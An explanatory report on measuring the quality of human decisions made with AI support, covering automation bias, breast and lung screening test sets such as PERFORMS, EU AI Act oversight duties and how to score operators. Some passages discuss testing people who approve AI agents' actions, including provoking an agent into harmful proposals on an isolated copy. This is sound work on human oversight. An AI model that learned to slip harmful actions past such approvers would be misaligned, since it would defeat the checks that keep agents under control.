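# Measuring and improving human decisions made with AI support across many operators

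## What it means to measure a person who decides with an AI tool

In AI-supported decision-making, a computer system offers a judgment on a case and a person makes the decision. Radiologists read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas, caseworkers see a risk score before they open a claimant's file, and moderators review posts that a classifier has flagged. Some people now approve or refuse actions proposed by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks step by step on a computer. An operator is a person who makes or approves decisions after seeing such a tool's output. Advice is that output, which may be a label, a score, a text or a proposed action.

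In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, quotes her and collects cases in which the checking failed. Finding out whether it fails in a given workplace requires measuring how good the operators' decisions are.

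### From case to outcome

When a case arrives, the tool produces advice, which the operator sees either immediately or after forming a first opinion. The operator then accepts, changes or rejects the advice. The decision has consequences, which may or may not show whether it was right.

A woman without symptoms has a screening mammogram, and software marks a region of the image and scores it. A radiologist then either recalls her for more tests or clears her. If she is recalled, further imaging and perhaps a biopsy will usually show within weeks whether she has cancer. If she is cleared, nothing more happens unless a tumour is found later, at the next screening round or through symptoms, and by then people can disagree about whether it was visible in the first image.

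Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's servers and asks a person for permission to delete a folder. The approver reads the command, perhaps with a line of explanation, and clicks yes or no. The agent's proposal is both the advice and the case to be decided. A radiologist could judge whether a woman has cancer with the software switched off, but an approver has nothing to decide without a proposal. People also learn the outcomes differently. Doctors follow up the cases that a radiologist flags, but a refused command never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. An approved command may do damage within minutes, or leak a password without anyone noticing for months.

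### What organisations report in place of decision quality

Many organisations report the tool's accuracy, but a manager can learn very little from it about how well each operator decides. Suppose a tool gives the right answer on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An operator who accepts every answer also gets 90 right, one who rejects only the ten wrong answers gets 100, and one who rejects ten right answers and accepts the rest gets 80. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, shows the risk of relying on operators to correct a tool. According to EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

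Trust is another stand-in. A questionnaire can record how much operators trust a tool, but people often act against their attitudes. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser could therefore have distrusted every category the algorithm assigned and still left it unchanged.

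Then there are the records of sign-off, which prove only that a person was present. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices on the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, and many processed them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, did look at behaviour and found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Even that figure is ambiguous. If the tool was wrong in one case in twenty and the officers rejected exactly those, 95% is a perfect score. (How to read override rates, and how to tell a discerning operator from a merely stubborn one, needs a method of its own.)

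### The basic measures

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar measure, but it is badly misleading for rare conditions. If 60 of 10,000 mammograms come from women with cancer, the prevalence (the share of cases that have the condition) is 0.6%. A radiologist who cleared everyone without looking would be 99.4% accurate and miss all 60 cancers.

Accuracy combines sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that the operator flags, and specificity, the share of cases without it that the operator clears. A radiologist who flags 51 of the 60 cancers has a sensitivity of 85%. If she also clears 9,443 of the 9,940 healthy women, her specificity is 95%. Her accuracy is then 94.9%, lower than the 99.4% of the colleague who cleared every woman without looking.

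Prevalence also affects how often a flag is correct. Of the 548 women this radiologist recalls, 51, or about 9%, have cancer. On a test set of 200 images, half of them cancers, she would flag 90 images with the same sensitivity and specificity and be right about 85 of them, or 94%. So the share of correct flags is close to useless as a measure of her skill unless the report also gives the prevalence.

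A tool usually produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more cancers and recalls more healthy women. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An operator who only says "recall" or "clear" has a single point on this plot, so a tool's AUC can't be compared directly with a person's sensitivity. To get a curve for the operator, researchers have to ask for graded ratings.

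The same measures apply to the approver if "the condition" means that the proposed action would do harm. Sensitivity is then the share of harmful proposals that the approver blocks, and specificity is the share of harmless proposals that the approver allows.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output because a system produced it, and to stop looking for evidence that the output is wrong. This leads to overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

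In a radiology experiment that EDPS cites, published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms beside suggested categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience when the suggestion was wrong. An explanation from the tool does not reliably prevent these errors. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes, and their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily readable explanation.

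Accepting wrong advice is not enough to show automation bias, because some cases are hard and the operator would have got them wrong alone. Only a comparison with unaided decisions on similar cases shows how much of the error came from the advice. Operators also accept bad recommendations for reasons that have little to do with machines. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and some from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, which training them to be wary of computers would not change.

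### Two meanings of calibration

Probability calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a tool labels a hundred lesions "80% likely to be malignant", about eighty should turn out malignant. The same applies to a person who says "I'm 80% sure". Calibration matters for interface design because the EDPS recommends that systems show operators confidence scores, and scores that are too high can lead operators to accept advice they should check.

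Operator calibration means bringing many operators' judgments to a common standard. If one radiologist recalls 4% of women and a colleague recalls 12% of a similar group, calibrating them means getting them to treat the same image in the same way. Operator calibration is independent of the tool's calibration. Even when a tool's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the people who use it may disagree about what to do when it gives a probability of 10%. Because a team can agree on everything and still be wrong, operator calibration requires correct answers as well as agreement.

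### Why routine work tells so little

The obvious way to assess an operator is to watch her work, and for most purposes it fails.

A tool worth using rarely gives wrong advice. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year at the prevalence above, which means she sees 30 cancers. If the tool misses one in ten, she has to find three without its help. A reader who on average catches only a third of the tool's misses will still, by chance, catch two or all three in about one year out of four. Waiting ten years for a better sample would not help much, since the hospital will have replaced the software by then. Operators also become less vigilant when a system seldom fails, an effect EDPS describes as well documented.

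As the two examples showed, the answers come late and unevenly, and there is the least evidence about women who were cleared and commands that were refused. Operators also see different cases. One radiologist's patients may have denser breast tissue, which is harder to read, so her lower score may reflect her cases rather than her skill.

Security screening has a partial remedy called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. Because the employer knows which images contain planted items, it can measure a detection rate during ordinary shifts. An organisation could similarly test the people who approve its AI agents' proposals by planting harmful ones that never reach a live system.

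### What European law asks

There is also a legal reason to measure in the European Union, where Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable them to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

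Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's summary in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025). She leaves open how to oversee more autonomous, agentic systems.

According to these accounts, neither article sets a detection rate or names a test. Article 14 requires that people be able to catch errors, which is weaker than requiring that they do so. But it also uses the word "effectively", and it is hard to see how anyone could defend a claim of effective oversight in a dispute without some evidence of what the overseers do when the system is wrong.

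The duties do not apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

- From 2 December 2027 the duties cover the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, among them recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and migration.
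- From 2 August 2028 they cover AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices.

The later date would normally apply to mammography software. For the agent approver, the classification depends on the agent's job. An agent that ranks job applicants probably falls under Annex III, while one that tidies servers probably falls under neither annex. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, having a person approve each step does not change the classification. Systems already on the market before these dates stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Some operators will therefore work for years with tools that the duty does not cover.

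Technical standards are supposed to turn the legal wording into requirements a company can follow. If the EU's Official Journal lists a standard as harmonised, a provider that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the matching article. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the only such standard so far covers quality management under Article 17. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German national standards institute, published the German edition as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October. Its table of contents lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, together less than a page long. According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a hospital that wants to test its own readers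 is not its main audience.

CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write these standards, adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up the AI drafts. After a positive enquiry, they skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. If the oversight draft takes that route, any changes critics want to its testing clause will have to wait for the second edition.

### Checklists and tests

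Langer and colleagues describe a continuum of ways an inspector could establish that oversight works, from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been told about overtrust and adequately trained, and whether a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period, and the inspector records whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override the right decisions. Empirical tests can also compare designs, for instance in a controlled experiment on several kinds of explanation.

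The case for the checklist is mostly practical. Auditors know the format, it costs little, and it tells a small firm without a compliance department what to do. That guidance matters because Langer and colleagues warn that legal uncertainty could put such firms off using AI at all. But every item describes only a precondition, and a person can sit through the training, know all about automation bias and still accept the next wrong answer. The list also has no natural end, since an auditor could keep adding requirements about skills, shift lengths and working conditions.

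Tests measure what the law is meant to achieve and can show how to improve it, but they are expensive and need people who know how to run behavioural studies. A result from credit scoring may not carry over to border control. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, such as after each software update or each change of staff, and a single study seldom settles a design question. Some failures also have no agreed right answer to score against. For example, no decision can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an overseer's record on unfair outputs depends on which definition the tester picks.

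Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and testing empirically when its results are unclear. But an office where trained staff click through every case, with a working stop button and complete logs, would get a clear result even though it needs the test. It would make more sense to choose where to test by how much harm a wrong decision can do, whatever the checklist result, and to keep the cost down by reusing one stored set of cases for all operators.

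## Why every operator should judge the same cases

The argument for giving all operators one stored set of cases has three premises:

1. Operators' routine caseloads differ, so their raw rates don't show who decides better.
2. Giving everyone identical cases removes that difference.
3. An operator's score on the set predicts the quality of her routine work.

Most of the doubt concerns the last premise. UK breast screening is the best place to examine it, because readers (the people who interpret the mammograms) have taken a common test for more than thirty years and the health service also keeps records of their routine work.

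### Routine caseloads

The share of women a breast-screening reader should recall depends on how many are being screened for the first time. Blanks, Wallis and colleagues (2018), in *An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests*, estimated that English readers could find almost all invasive cancers and high-risk early ones while recalling fewer than 7% of women at a first screen and fewer than 4% at later screens. Suppose two readers both recall exactly 7% of women at a first screen and 4% at later screens. If half of the first reader's women are there for the first time, she recalls 5.5% overall. If only one in ten of the second reader's women are, she recalls 4.3%.

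Equipment also affects how many cancers a reader finds. Between 2008 and 2015, English screening centres replaced film with digital mammography. In a companion analysis, Blanks and colleagues found that detection rose from 6.95 to 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women after the switch, with almost no change in recall. A reader whose centre switched early would have looked better than an equally skilled reader whose centre switched later.

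Babar, Selby and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*. In England's program, radiologists check the CT scans of current and former smokers for small growths called nodules. The authors' company, HLH Imaging Group, reports about 85% of these scans and tracks how often each radiologist refers someone for further review. A radiologist can follow the protocol exactly and still exceed the national referral limit because of the population her site serves. Her rate also varies by chance. With 125 scans in a quarter and a true referral rate of 5%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so HLH calls someone an outlier only after two quarters in a row above the limit. HLH also lacks a correct answer for most scans, so it has to assume that a radiologist closer to the average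 is more often right.

With a stored set, every reader sees the same images, and the organisers can choose cases with known answers. The set may still put some readers at a disadvantage. For example, it may leave out a woman's earlier mammograms, which handicaps readers used to comparing old images with new ones. But that is a much smaller problem than comparing readers who never saw the same patient.

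### PERFORMS

PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) is the UK's test for breast screening readers. It began in 1991, and in its early years the organisers sent sets of cases around the country by courier with answer booklets. All UK readers must take part, and a new set of 60 cases comes out twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). The readers are radiologists, breast clinicians, and radiographers (the staff who normally take the images) with advanced training.

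Each year PERFORMS collects difficult, anonymised cases from UK screening centres, and experienced radiologists judge their difficulty and suitability. Every cancer in a set has been confirmed by biopsy. A normal case qualifies only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was also normal.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) reports the mix of cases in ten consecutive sets used between 2012 and 2023. Of the 600 women's 1,200 breasts, 827 were normal, 55 had benign findings and 318 had cancer. Between about a quarter and a half of the women therefore had cancer, depending on how many had it in both breasts, compared with about 8 in 1,000 in routine screening. A set with more rare or difficult cases than routine work contains is called an enriched set. The organisers can vary the mix, and in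 October 2021 they offered an optional set in which 45 of the 60 cases were normal or benign, to help readers avoid needless recalls.

PERFORMS sends the images to each centre's technical staff, who load them onto the system the reader already uses. She marks anything suspicious and rates each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and a rating of 3 or more counts as a recall. At the end of the set she sees how her answers compare with the pathology results and the expert panel's opinion. Once everyone has finished, she also sees how she compares with her peers.

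The organisers flag a reader as an outlier when her score is below the 25th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They apply this rule to the share of cancers found and to the AUC. They contact outliers, notify the regional quality assurance office, and offer support and training.

*Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) shows how the rule works in practice. In the study, 110 readers from six countries read 38 PERFORMS cases, plus two for practice. The share of cancers found ran from 0% to 100%, with quartiles at 61.1% and 88.9%, which put the cutoff at 19.4%. Three readers fell below it. But a reader who missed 14 of the 18 cancerous breasts would have scored 22% and not been flagged. Because the rule measures distance from colleagues, it can miss very poor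 work when colleagues vary this much. An organisation copying the method should add a fixed minimum score.

Having every operator judge the same cases can show differences that routine figures would obscure. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, Chen (2016) compared 59 new readers with 726 experienced readers on one PERFORMS set. The new readers detected 72% of the cancers and the experienced readers 86%. Since everyone judged the same images, differences between patients cannot explain the gap.

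### Do the scores predict routine work?

England's screening service records how many women each reader recalls and how many cancers the reader finds, so test results can be compared with performance in real screening. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance*, matched three years of these records to test results for 533 readers. For each reader, they compared the share of recalls that turned out to be cancer in the test with the same share in real screening. The correlation was 0.141 on Kendall's tau, a measure based on how often two rankings agree, although they call it strong. This means that, for two readers picked at random, the one who did better in the test also did better in practice about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

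Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared 447 readers' AUC on the PERFORMS test with their real screening records. AUC had a correlation of 0.19 with real cancer detection, so it accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between readers. Its correlation with real recall rates was -0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

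A comparison of 452 readers over 2013 to 2016 gave similar numbers: 0.18 for detection, 0.15 for recall and 0.26 for the share of recalls that were cancer. The 56 readers whom PERFORMS had flagged as outliers on at least one set found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in routine screening, and the other 396 found 7.9. The two groups' recall rates were almost the same. Over 5,000 women the difference in detection comes to three or four cancers, some of which a second reader would catch. This difference is useful for comparing the groups but not very useful for judging one reader, because detection rates varied widely within both groups. If the rates follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen flagged reader would have a higher detection rate than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 37% of the time.

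A decent defence of the test is that the real-life figures are very noisy. A reader who meets the minimum of 1,500 first readings a year sees about 35 cancers in three years. At that volume, chance alone would spread detection rates by about 1.3 per 1,000 (one standard deviation), and the actual spread among the 452 readers was about 1.55. Even a perfect test of skill could then reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with the recorded rates. The observed correlation of 0.18 or 0.19 looks better against that ceiling, but with this much noise, the records can't show whether the test is a moderately good predictor of skill or a fairly poor one. The evidence is also incomplete, because 124 of the 706 readers invited to the comparison declined to share their records, and readers who suspect they are doing badly have more reason to decline.

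*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* reports a much higher correlation, 0.69. It followed 41 readers around the year they first took a test set, and those with higher test sensitivity had a larger rise in their real detection rate afterwards. But the correlation is with the change in detection rate, which training might also cause, and 41 readers is a small group.

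The near absence of a link with recall is easier to explain. When a reader recalls someone in a test, no woman gets a worrying letter and no clinic loses an appointment. Readers know this and may recall more freely. Managers would do better to measure recall from routine records, which contain enough recalls within months, provided they allow for caseload. A test is more useful for measuring detection, because a cancer missed in routine screening may take years to surface.

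So the third premise holds only in a weak form. A very low test score is a good reason to look more closely at someone's work, as Michalopoulou and colleagues recommend, but it isn't enough to decide whether that person should keep reading.

### PERFECTS, the lung version

England's lung screening programme has a similar test, PERFECTS (Performance Evaluation for CT Screening). Under NHS England's *Quality assurance standards prepared for the lung cancer screening programme* (2019; third version, February 2025), a radiologist must take the test at least once a year to keep reporting for the programme. A newcomer who starts after the annual deadline has three months to take it. The test has 100 exercises on finding nodules, interpreting them and deciding what to do about them, at both first and follow-up scans. It takes four to six hours, and radiologists can complete it in stages.

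PERFECTS sorts outliers by how many standard deviations they lie from the mean. According to Babar and colleagues, the organisers may only monitor a mild outlier at the next round, while a severe outlier may have to retake the test and discuss the result with the radiologist in charge. They also note that nobody has yet checked PERFECTS scores against real lung screening. The correlations from breast screening are weak, so it would be unwise to assume they carry over.

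### AI systems on the same sets

Because the cases are stored, researchers can run an AI system on them years later and compare it with everyone who took the test. Taib and colleagues did this in 2023 with Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial program that gives each suspicious area a score from 0 to 100. They used the ten PERFORMS sets, which 1,258 UK readers had together judged. The maker recommends recalling at a score of 10 or more.

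| Measure | Average reader | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, judging each breast | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| AUC, when the cancer's location must also be right | 0.851 | 0.929 |
| Sensitivity, per breast | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity, per breast | 79.2% | 87.4% |

The difference in sensitivity is well within what chance could produce, but the difference in specificity is not. When the threshold was lowered until the program's specificity matched the readers', its sensitivity rose to 92.1%, but its lead over the readers was just short of statistically significant.

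An earlier comparison by the same Nottingham group found a smaller gap between AI and readers. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* reports that an AI system performed about as well as 552 readers on two PERFORMS sets, with 90 to 91% sensitivity and 76 to 77% specificity, when the researchers set its threshold using the readers' average.

Lunit funded the larger comparison, although Taib and colleagues state that it had no part in producing the work. The test may also favour a program. A person who knows that no patient is involved may recall more freely, while a program applies the same threshold regardless. Experts chose cases that people find hard, which are not necessarily hard for software. Readers also had only five ratings to choose from, while the program had a hundred-point scale. Taib and colleagues calculated the AUC by joining points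 with straight lines, which tends to understate the area when there are few points.

### What the score means if the reader has no tool

In both comparisons the people and the AI worked separately. Both tests most likely measure readers' unaided performance, although Michalopoulou and colleagues mention no rule on AI use in their account of PERFORMS, and NHS England mentions none in its description of PERFECTS. PERFORMS readers work at their usual screens, so AI marks would appear only if the centre's software processed the test images. For PERFECTS, Babar and colleagues describe a web viewer with measurement and annotation tools and mention no AI in it.

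In lung screening, testing radiologists without AI doesn't closely match how they work. *How to Translate Quality Standards Into Good Lung Cancer Screening Programmes* (Burzić, O'Dowd and Baldwin, 2026) lists nodule-detection software among the recommended tools, and HLH has nodule AI built into its reading system. An unaided score is still useful because the software can fail to process a scan, leaving the radiologist to read it without help. NHS England's report form includes this failure as a possible answer when it asks whether detection software was available.

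A radiologist's score on a lung screening test taken without the software doesn't show whether she would spot a nodule that the software missed, or dismiss a false one that it marked. A strong unaided reader may accept bad advice, and a weaker one may doubt the software when it is wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists has a separate audit template for the software, in which an experienced radiologist identifies the false nodules it has marked and the hospital reports them to the supplier. Neither the test nor the audit measures the decisions that she makes with the software's advice.

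### Building a set for assisted work

A test of assisted work needs wrong-advice cases, in which the tool's advice is incorrect. If the tool errs on 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 will contain about three wrong-advice cases, and about one such sample in twenty will contain none. Three errors are too few to tell operators apart, just as they were in a year of routine reading. With 40 wrong-advice cases, an operator who catches half of them has a score with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough only to separate very good operators from very poor ones.

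Collecting 40 errors takes about 800 random cases. No operator has to read all 800, because a computer can run the tool over an archive and compare its output with the reference answers. Collecting the errors that matter most may require a far larger archive. If 0.6% of women have cancer and the tool misses one cancer in ten, it takes about 33,000 mammograms to collect 20 missed cancers.

Archives already enriched with cancers make it much easier to find cases where the AI's advice is wrong. On the ten PERFORMS sets, Lunit's program missed 36 of the 318 cancerous breasts and wrongly flagged 111 of the 882 others, for a total of 147 errors. A single set, however, would contain only three or four of the missed cancers on average.

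An organisation could build its set in this way:

1. Run the current version of the tool over an archive of cases with known answers, and save its advice exactly as operators would see it, including scores, marks and explanations.
2. Separate the misses from the false alarms, since an operator may be good at catching only one of them.
3. Draw, for example, 20 misses, 20 false alarms and 80 cases with right advice.
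4. Make sure that many of the 80 are as hard as the 40. Otherwise operators can score well by ignoring the tool whenever a case looks difficult.
5. Show everyone the same saved advice, and hold back the answers until they have finished.

Real errors are better than invented ones, because an invented error may look unlike anything the tool would produce. But real errors may be too rare to use when testing the people who approve an AI agent's actions. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, finding 40 real examples would take about 40,000 logged proposals, and somebody would have to work out which ones were harmful. It is more practical to write harmful proposals, or to provoke the agent into making them on an isolated copy of the system. A reviewer who knows the agent well should then check that they look like its normal proposals.

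### Objections to enriched sets

The tool is wrong on a third of the cases in the set above, compared with a twentieth in routine work. Operators may conclude that it is unreliable and start overriding it more than usual. Better operators notice more of the errors, so the set may change their behaviour the most. It helps to hold back the answers and to warn everyone beforehand that the set contains more errors than usual. In the six-country test, Michalopoulou and colleagues told readers that their set held many extra cancers but not how many.

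Spreading the wrong-advice cases over several sets would help more. With 13 in each of three sets of 120, the error rate falls to about 11%, but at two sets a year the organisation waits more than a year for a usable score. The UK schemes provide no evidence on how much this matters, since their readers probably get no advice during the test. Comparisons between operators are probably affected less than absolute scores, because every operator sees the same error rate.

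A related problem is the prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones, partly because they stop searching sooner and partly because they want stronger evidence before they report anything. A reader who expects a cancer in every third or fourth case is therefore likely to find a larger share of them than she would in a normal week. The same should apply to the tool's errors, because an operator who sees one every few minutes has more reason to keep checking than one who hasn't seen any for a month. An operator's score on the set is probably closer to her best performance than to her usual performance. Reweighting the results to match the routine mix of cases can't correct for this change in behaviour.

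Knowing about the test can also change behaviour. The lack of a link between recall on tests and recall in real work fits this explanation, and the effect may be larger for people who approve agents' actions. Someone who clicks through two hundred requests on a busy afternoon can read every line of the next hundred if she knows they are a test. Secretly inserted test cases avoid this problem but take much longer to collect, and the two methods work best together. If an operator does well on the open test and badly on the hidden cases, she has the skill but isn't using it, so more training probably wouldn't help.

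The cases and answers in a set also become known, because operators remember striking cases, talk to each other, and see the answers when a test gives feedback. PERFORMS deals with this by issuing new sets, which requires a steady supply of cases and a panel willing to review them. An organisation with fewer cases could make several versions of its set that share a few cases, so it can check whether one version is harder than another.

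Breast screening sets need reliable answers, so a case counts as normal only if a mammogram three years later is also normal. Every normal image in a new set is therefore at least three years old. This is acceptable while imaging technology stays the same, but a set of film mammograms would have been of little use to centres that had switched to digital images. With AI agents, the answers are often available sooner, but the proposals also go out of date sooner as the agents take on new tasks.

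A software update makes the saved advice out of date, although the images and correct answers stay valid. Burzić and colleagues mention this problem for software that measures nodule volume. After an update, the programme should confirm that the calibration hasn't changed, or the software should prompt the radiologist to measure earlier nodules again. With a stored set, the organisation has to run the new version over the whole archive and work out again which cases have wrong advice. If the update corrects the advice on 15 of the 40 cases with wrong advice, the organisation needs 15 new ones, which is a good reason to keep an archive much larger than the set. Operators' scores from before and after the update are comparable only on the cases where both versions gave the same advice.

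## Reference answers and common scoring criteria

Every case in a shared set needs a reference answer against which an organisation scores the operators' decisions. It can come from a later outcome, a definitive test or an expert panel. PERFORMS combines all three, but most fields lack at least one of them.

### Where the answers come from

A later outcome is whatever happened after the decision, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. It is easy to collect, but the decision may have changed it. If a caseworker predicts that a family will lose its home and arranges help with the rent, the family may keep the home, and her prediction will look like a false alarm. An outcome can also reflect something that began after the decision. If a tumour begins to grow a year after a mammogram, the radiologist who cleared the woman will seem to have missed it. A rejected loan or a refused command has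 no outcome to score the decision against.

A definitive test, such as a biopsy, is usually closer to the truth, but people get one only when somebody suspects a problem. Suppose 60 screened women have cancer and their readers send 51 of them for biopsy. A case set built from the biopsy records leaves out the other nine, so an operator who would miss only those nine scores 100% when her true sensitivity is 85%. Statisticians call this verification bias. For an AI agent's proposals, the nearest equivalent of a biopsy is running the command on an isolated copy of the system. This also works for commands the operator refused, although the copy may not show that another company's service depended on a folder the command deleted.

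An expert panel can judge any case, and it may be the only source of reference answers for questions such as whether a post breaks a platform's rules. But experts who trained together can share a mistake, and junior members may defer to the senior one in a meeting. Having each expert answer alone before any discussion reduces the deference but doesn't correct shared mistakes.

### Three hard cases

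A sound decision can end badly. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, the log shows a fresh backup, and the approver agrees. If one backup in 500 is corrupt, she will do damage about once in 500 such approvals, and scoring by outcome counts that approval as an error although it looked the same as the other 499. This gives approvers a reason to refuse harmless requests. It is better for a panel to judge the decision on what the approver could have known, and to do so before learning the result, because people judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly, a tendency called outcome bias.

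In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, some with a voice-based AI assistant. The adjudicators accepted a broad diagnosis in place of the exact one only if the information available in primary care was not enough to distinguish the subtypes.

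Experts may also disagree for good reasons. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial of how physicians manage patients, gives the example of a 2 cm lung nodule found by accident in a hospital patient. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return, while a scheduled one may be best if the health system can guarantee follow-up. A patient who dislikes invasive procedures might have a PET scan first, and one with a short life expectancy might only need repeat scans. If the case description leaves out these facts, a three-to-two vote reflects which patient most of the experts imagined. The organisers can add the missing facts until the experts agree, or accept several answers. If neither works, they should drop the case from the scores and keep it for discussion.

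The most damaging flaw in a test of assisted work is a panel that saw the AI's advice before setting the reference answers. Suppose the tool is wrong on 10 of 100 cases and the panel follows it on four of those. An operator who is right on every case scores 96, while one who accepts all the advice scores 94, so the real ten-point gap shrinks to two. If the panel followed the tool on six of its errors, the operator who accepts everything would score higher. Cusacovich and colleagues took their cases from a library that seven physicians had already validated, so their assistant could not influence the reference diagnoses.

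### Right or wrong, and at what cost

The simplest score counts correct decisions. For example, if two operators read the same 200 cases, 50 of them cancers, and one's only error is a missed cancer while the other's only error is a needless recall, both score 199. Hardly anyone considers these errors equally bad. Cost weights correct this by giving each kind of error its own number of penalty points.

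| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 4 | 1 |
| Needless recalls | 10 | 25 |
| Penalty if all errors count as 1 | 14 | 26 |
| Penalty if a miss counts as 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Penalty per 10,000 routine cases if a miss counts as 10 | 711 | 1,669 |

A makes fewer errors in total, but B is better if a miss counts as more than five needless recalls.

The last row reverses the ranking again. Cancers make up a quarter of the cases in the set but only 0.6% in routine screening, so the set greatly overstates how common misses are. At the routine rate, A would miss about five cancers in 10,000 women and B about one, but B would recall nearly 1,000 more healthy women. B would come out ahead only if a miss counted as more than about 276 needless recalls. Anyone who applies cost weights to an enriched set should therefore first convert the errors to rates and apply those to the routine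 mix. They should also agree on the weights before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards could put either operator ahead.

### Stated probabilities

An operator who says "70% likely to be malignant" gives more information than one who says "recall". The Brier score measures the accuracy of such probabilities. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

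Suppose two radiologists estimate the probability that each of four lesions is malignant, and the first and third turn out to be. One radiologist gives probabilities of 80%, 30%, 40% and 10%. Her squared errors are 0.04, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01, and their mean, her Brier score, is 0.125. Her colleague gives 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. His squared errors are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so his Brier score is 0.25. With a cutoff at 50%, both classify every lesion correctly except the third, but his score is worse because he was certain that lesion was harmless. Someone who said 50% every time would also have scored 0.25.

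Operators can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a radiologist believes the chance is 70% and says so, she can expect a Brier score of 0.21 on that case. If she rounds up to 100%, she can expect 0.30, which is worse.

A low Brier score, like high accuracy, means little when the condition is rare. Someone who gives every woman in routine screening a 0.6% chance of cancer scores about 0.006 without looking at any images. The score is useful only when compared with this baseline or with other operators' scores on the same cases.

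### Scoring the reasoning: the Goh trial

An operator can reach the right answer for bad reasons, and some decisions have no single right answer. In both cases, organisations can score the reasoning against a rubric, a written list of what earns points.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, that later researchers have copied and argued about. In late 2023 they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, the language model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. The cases came from an unpublished collection, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

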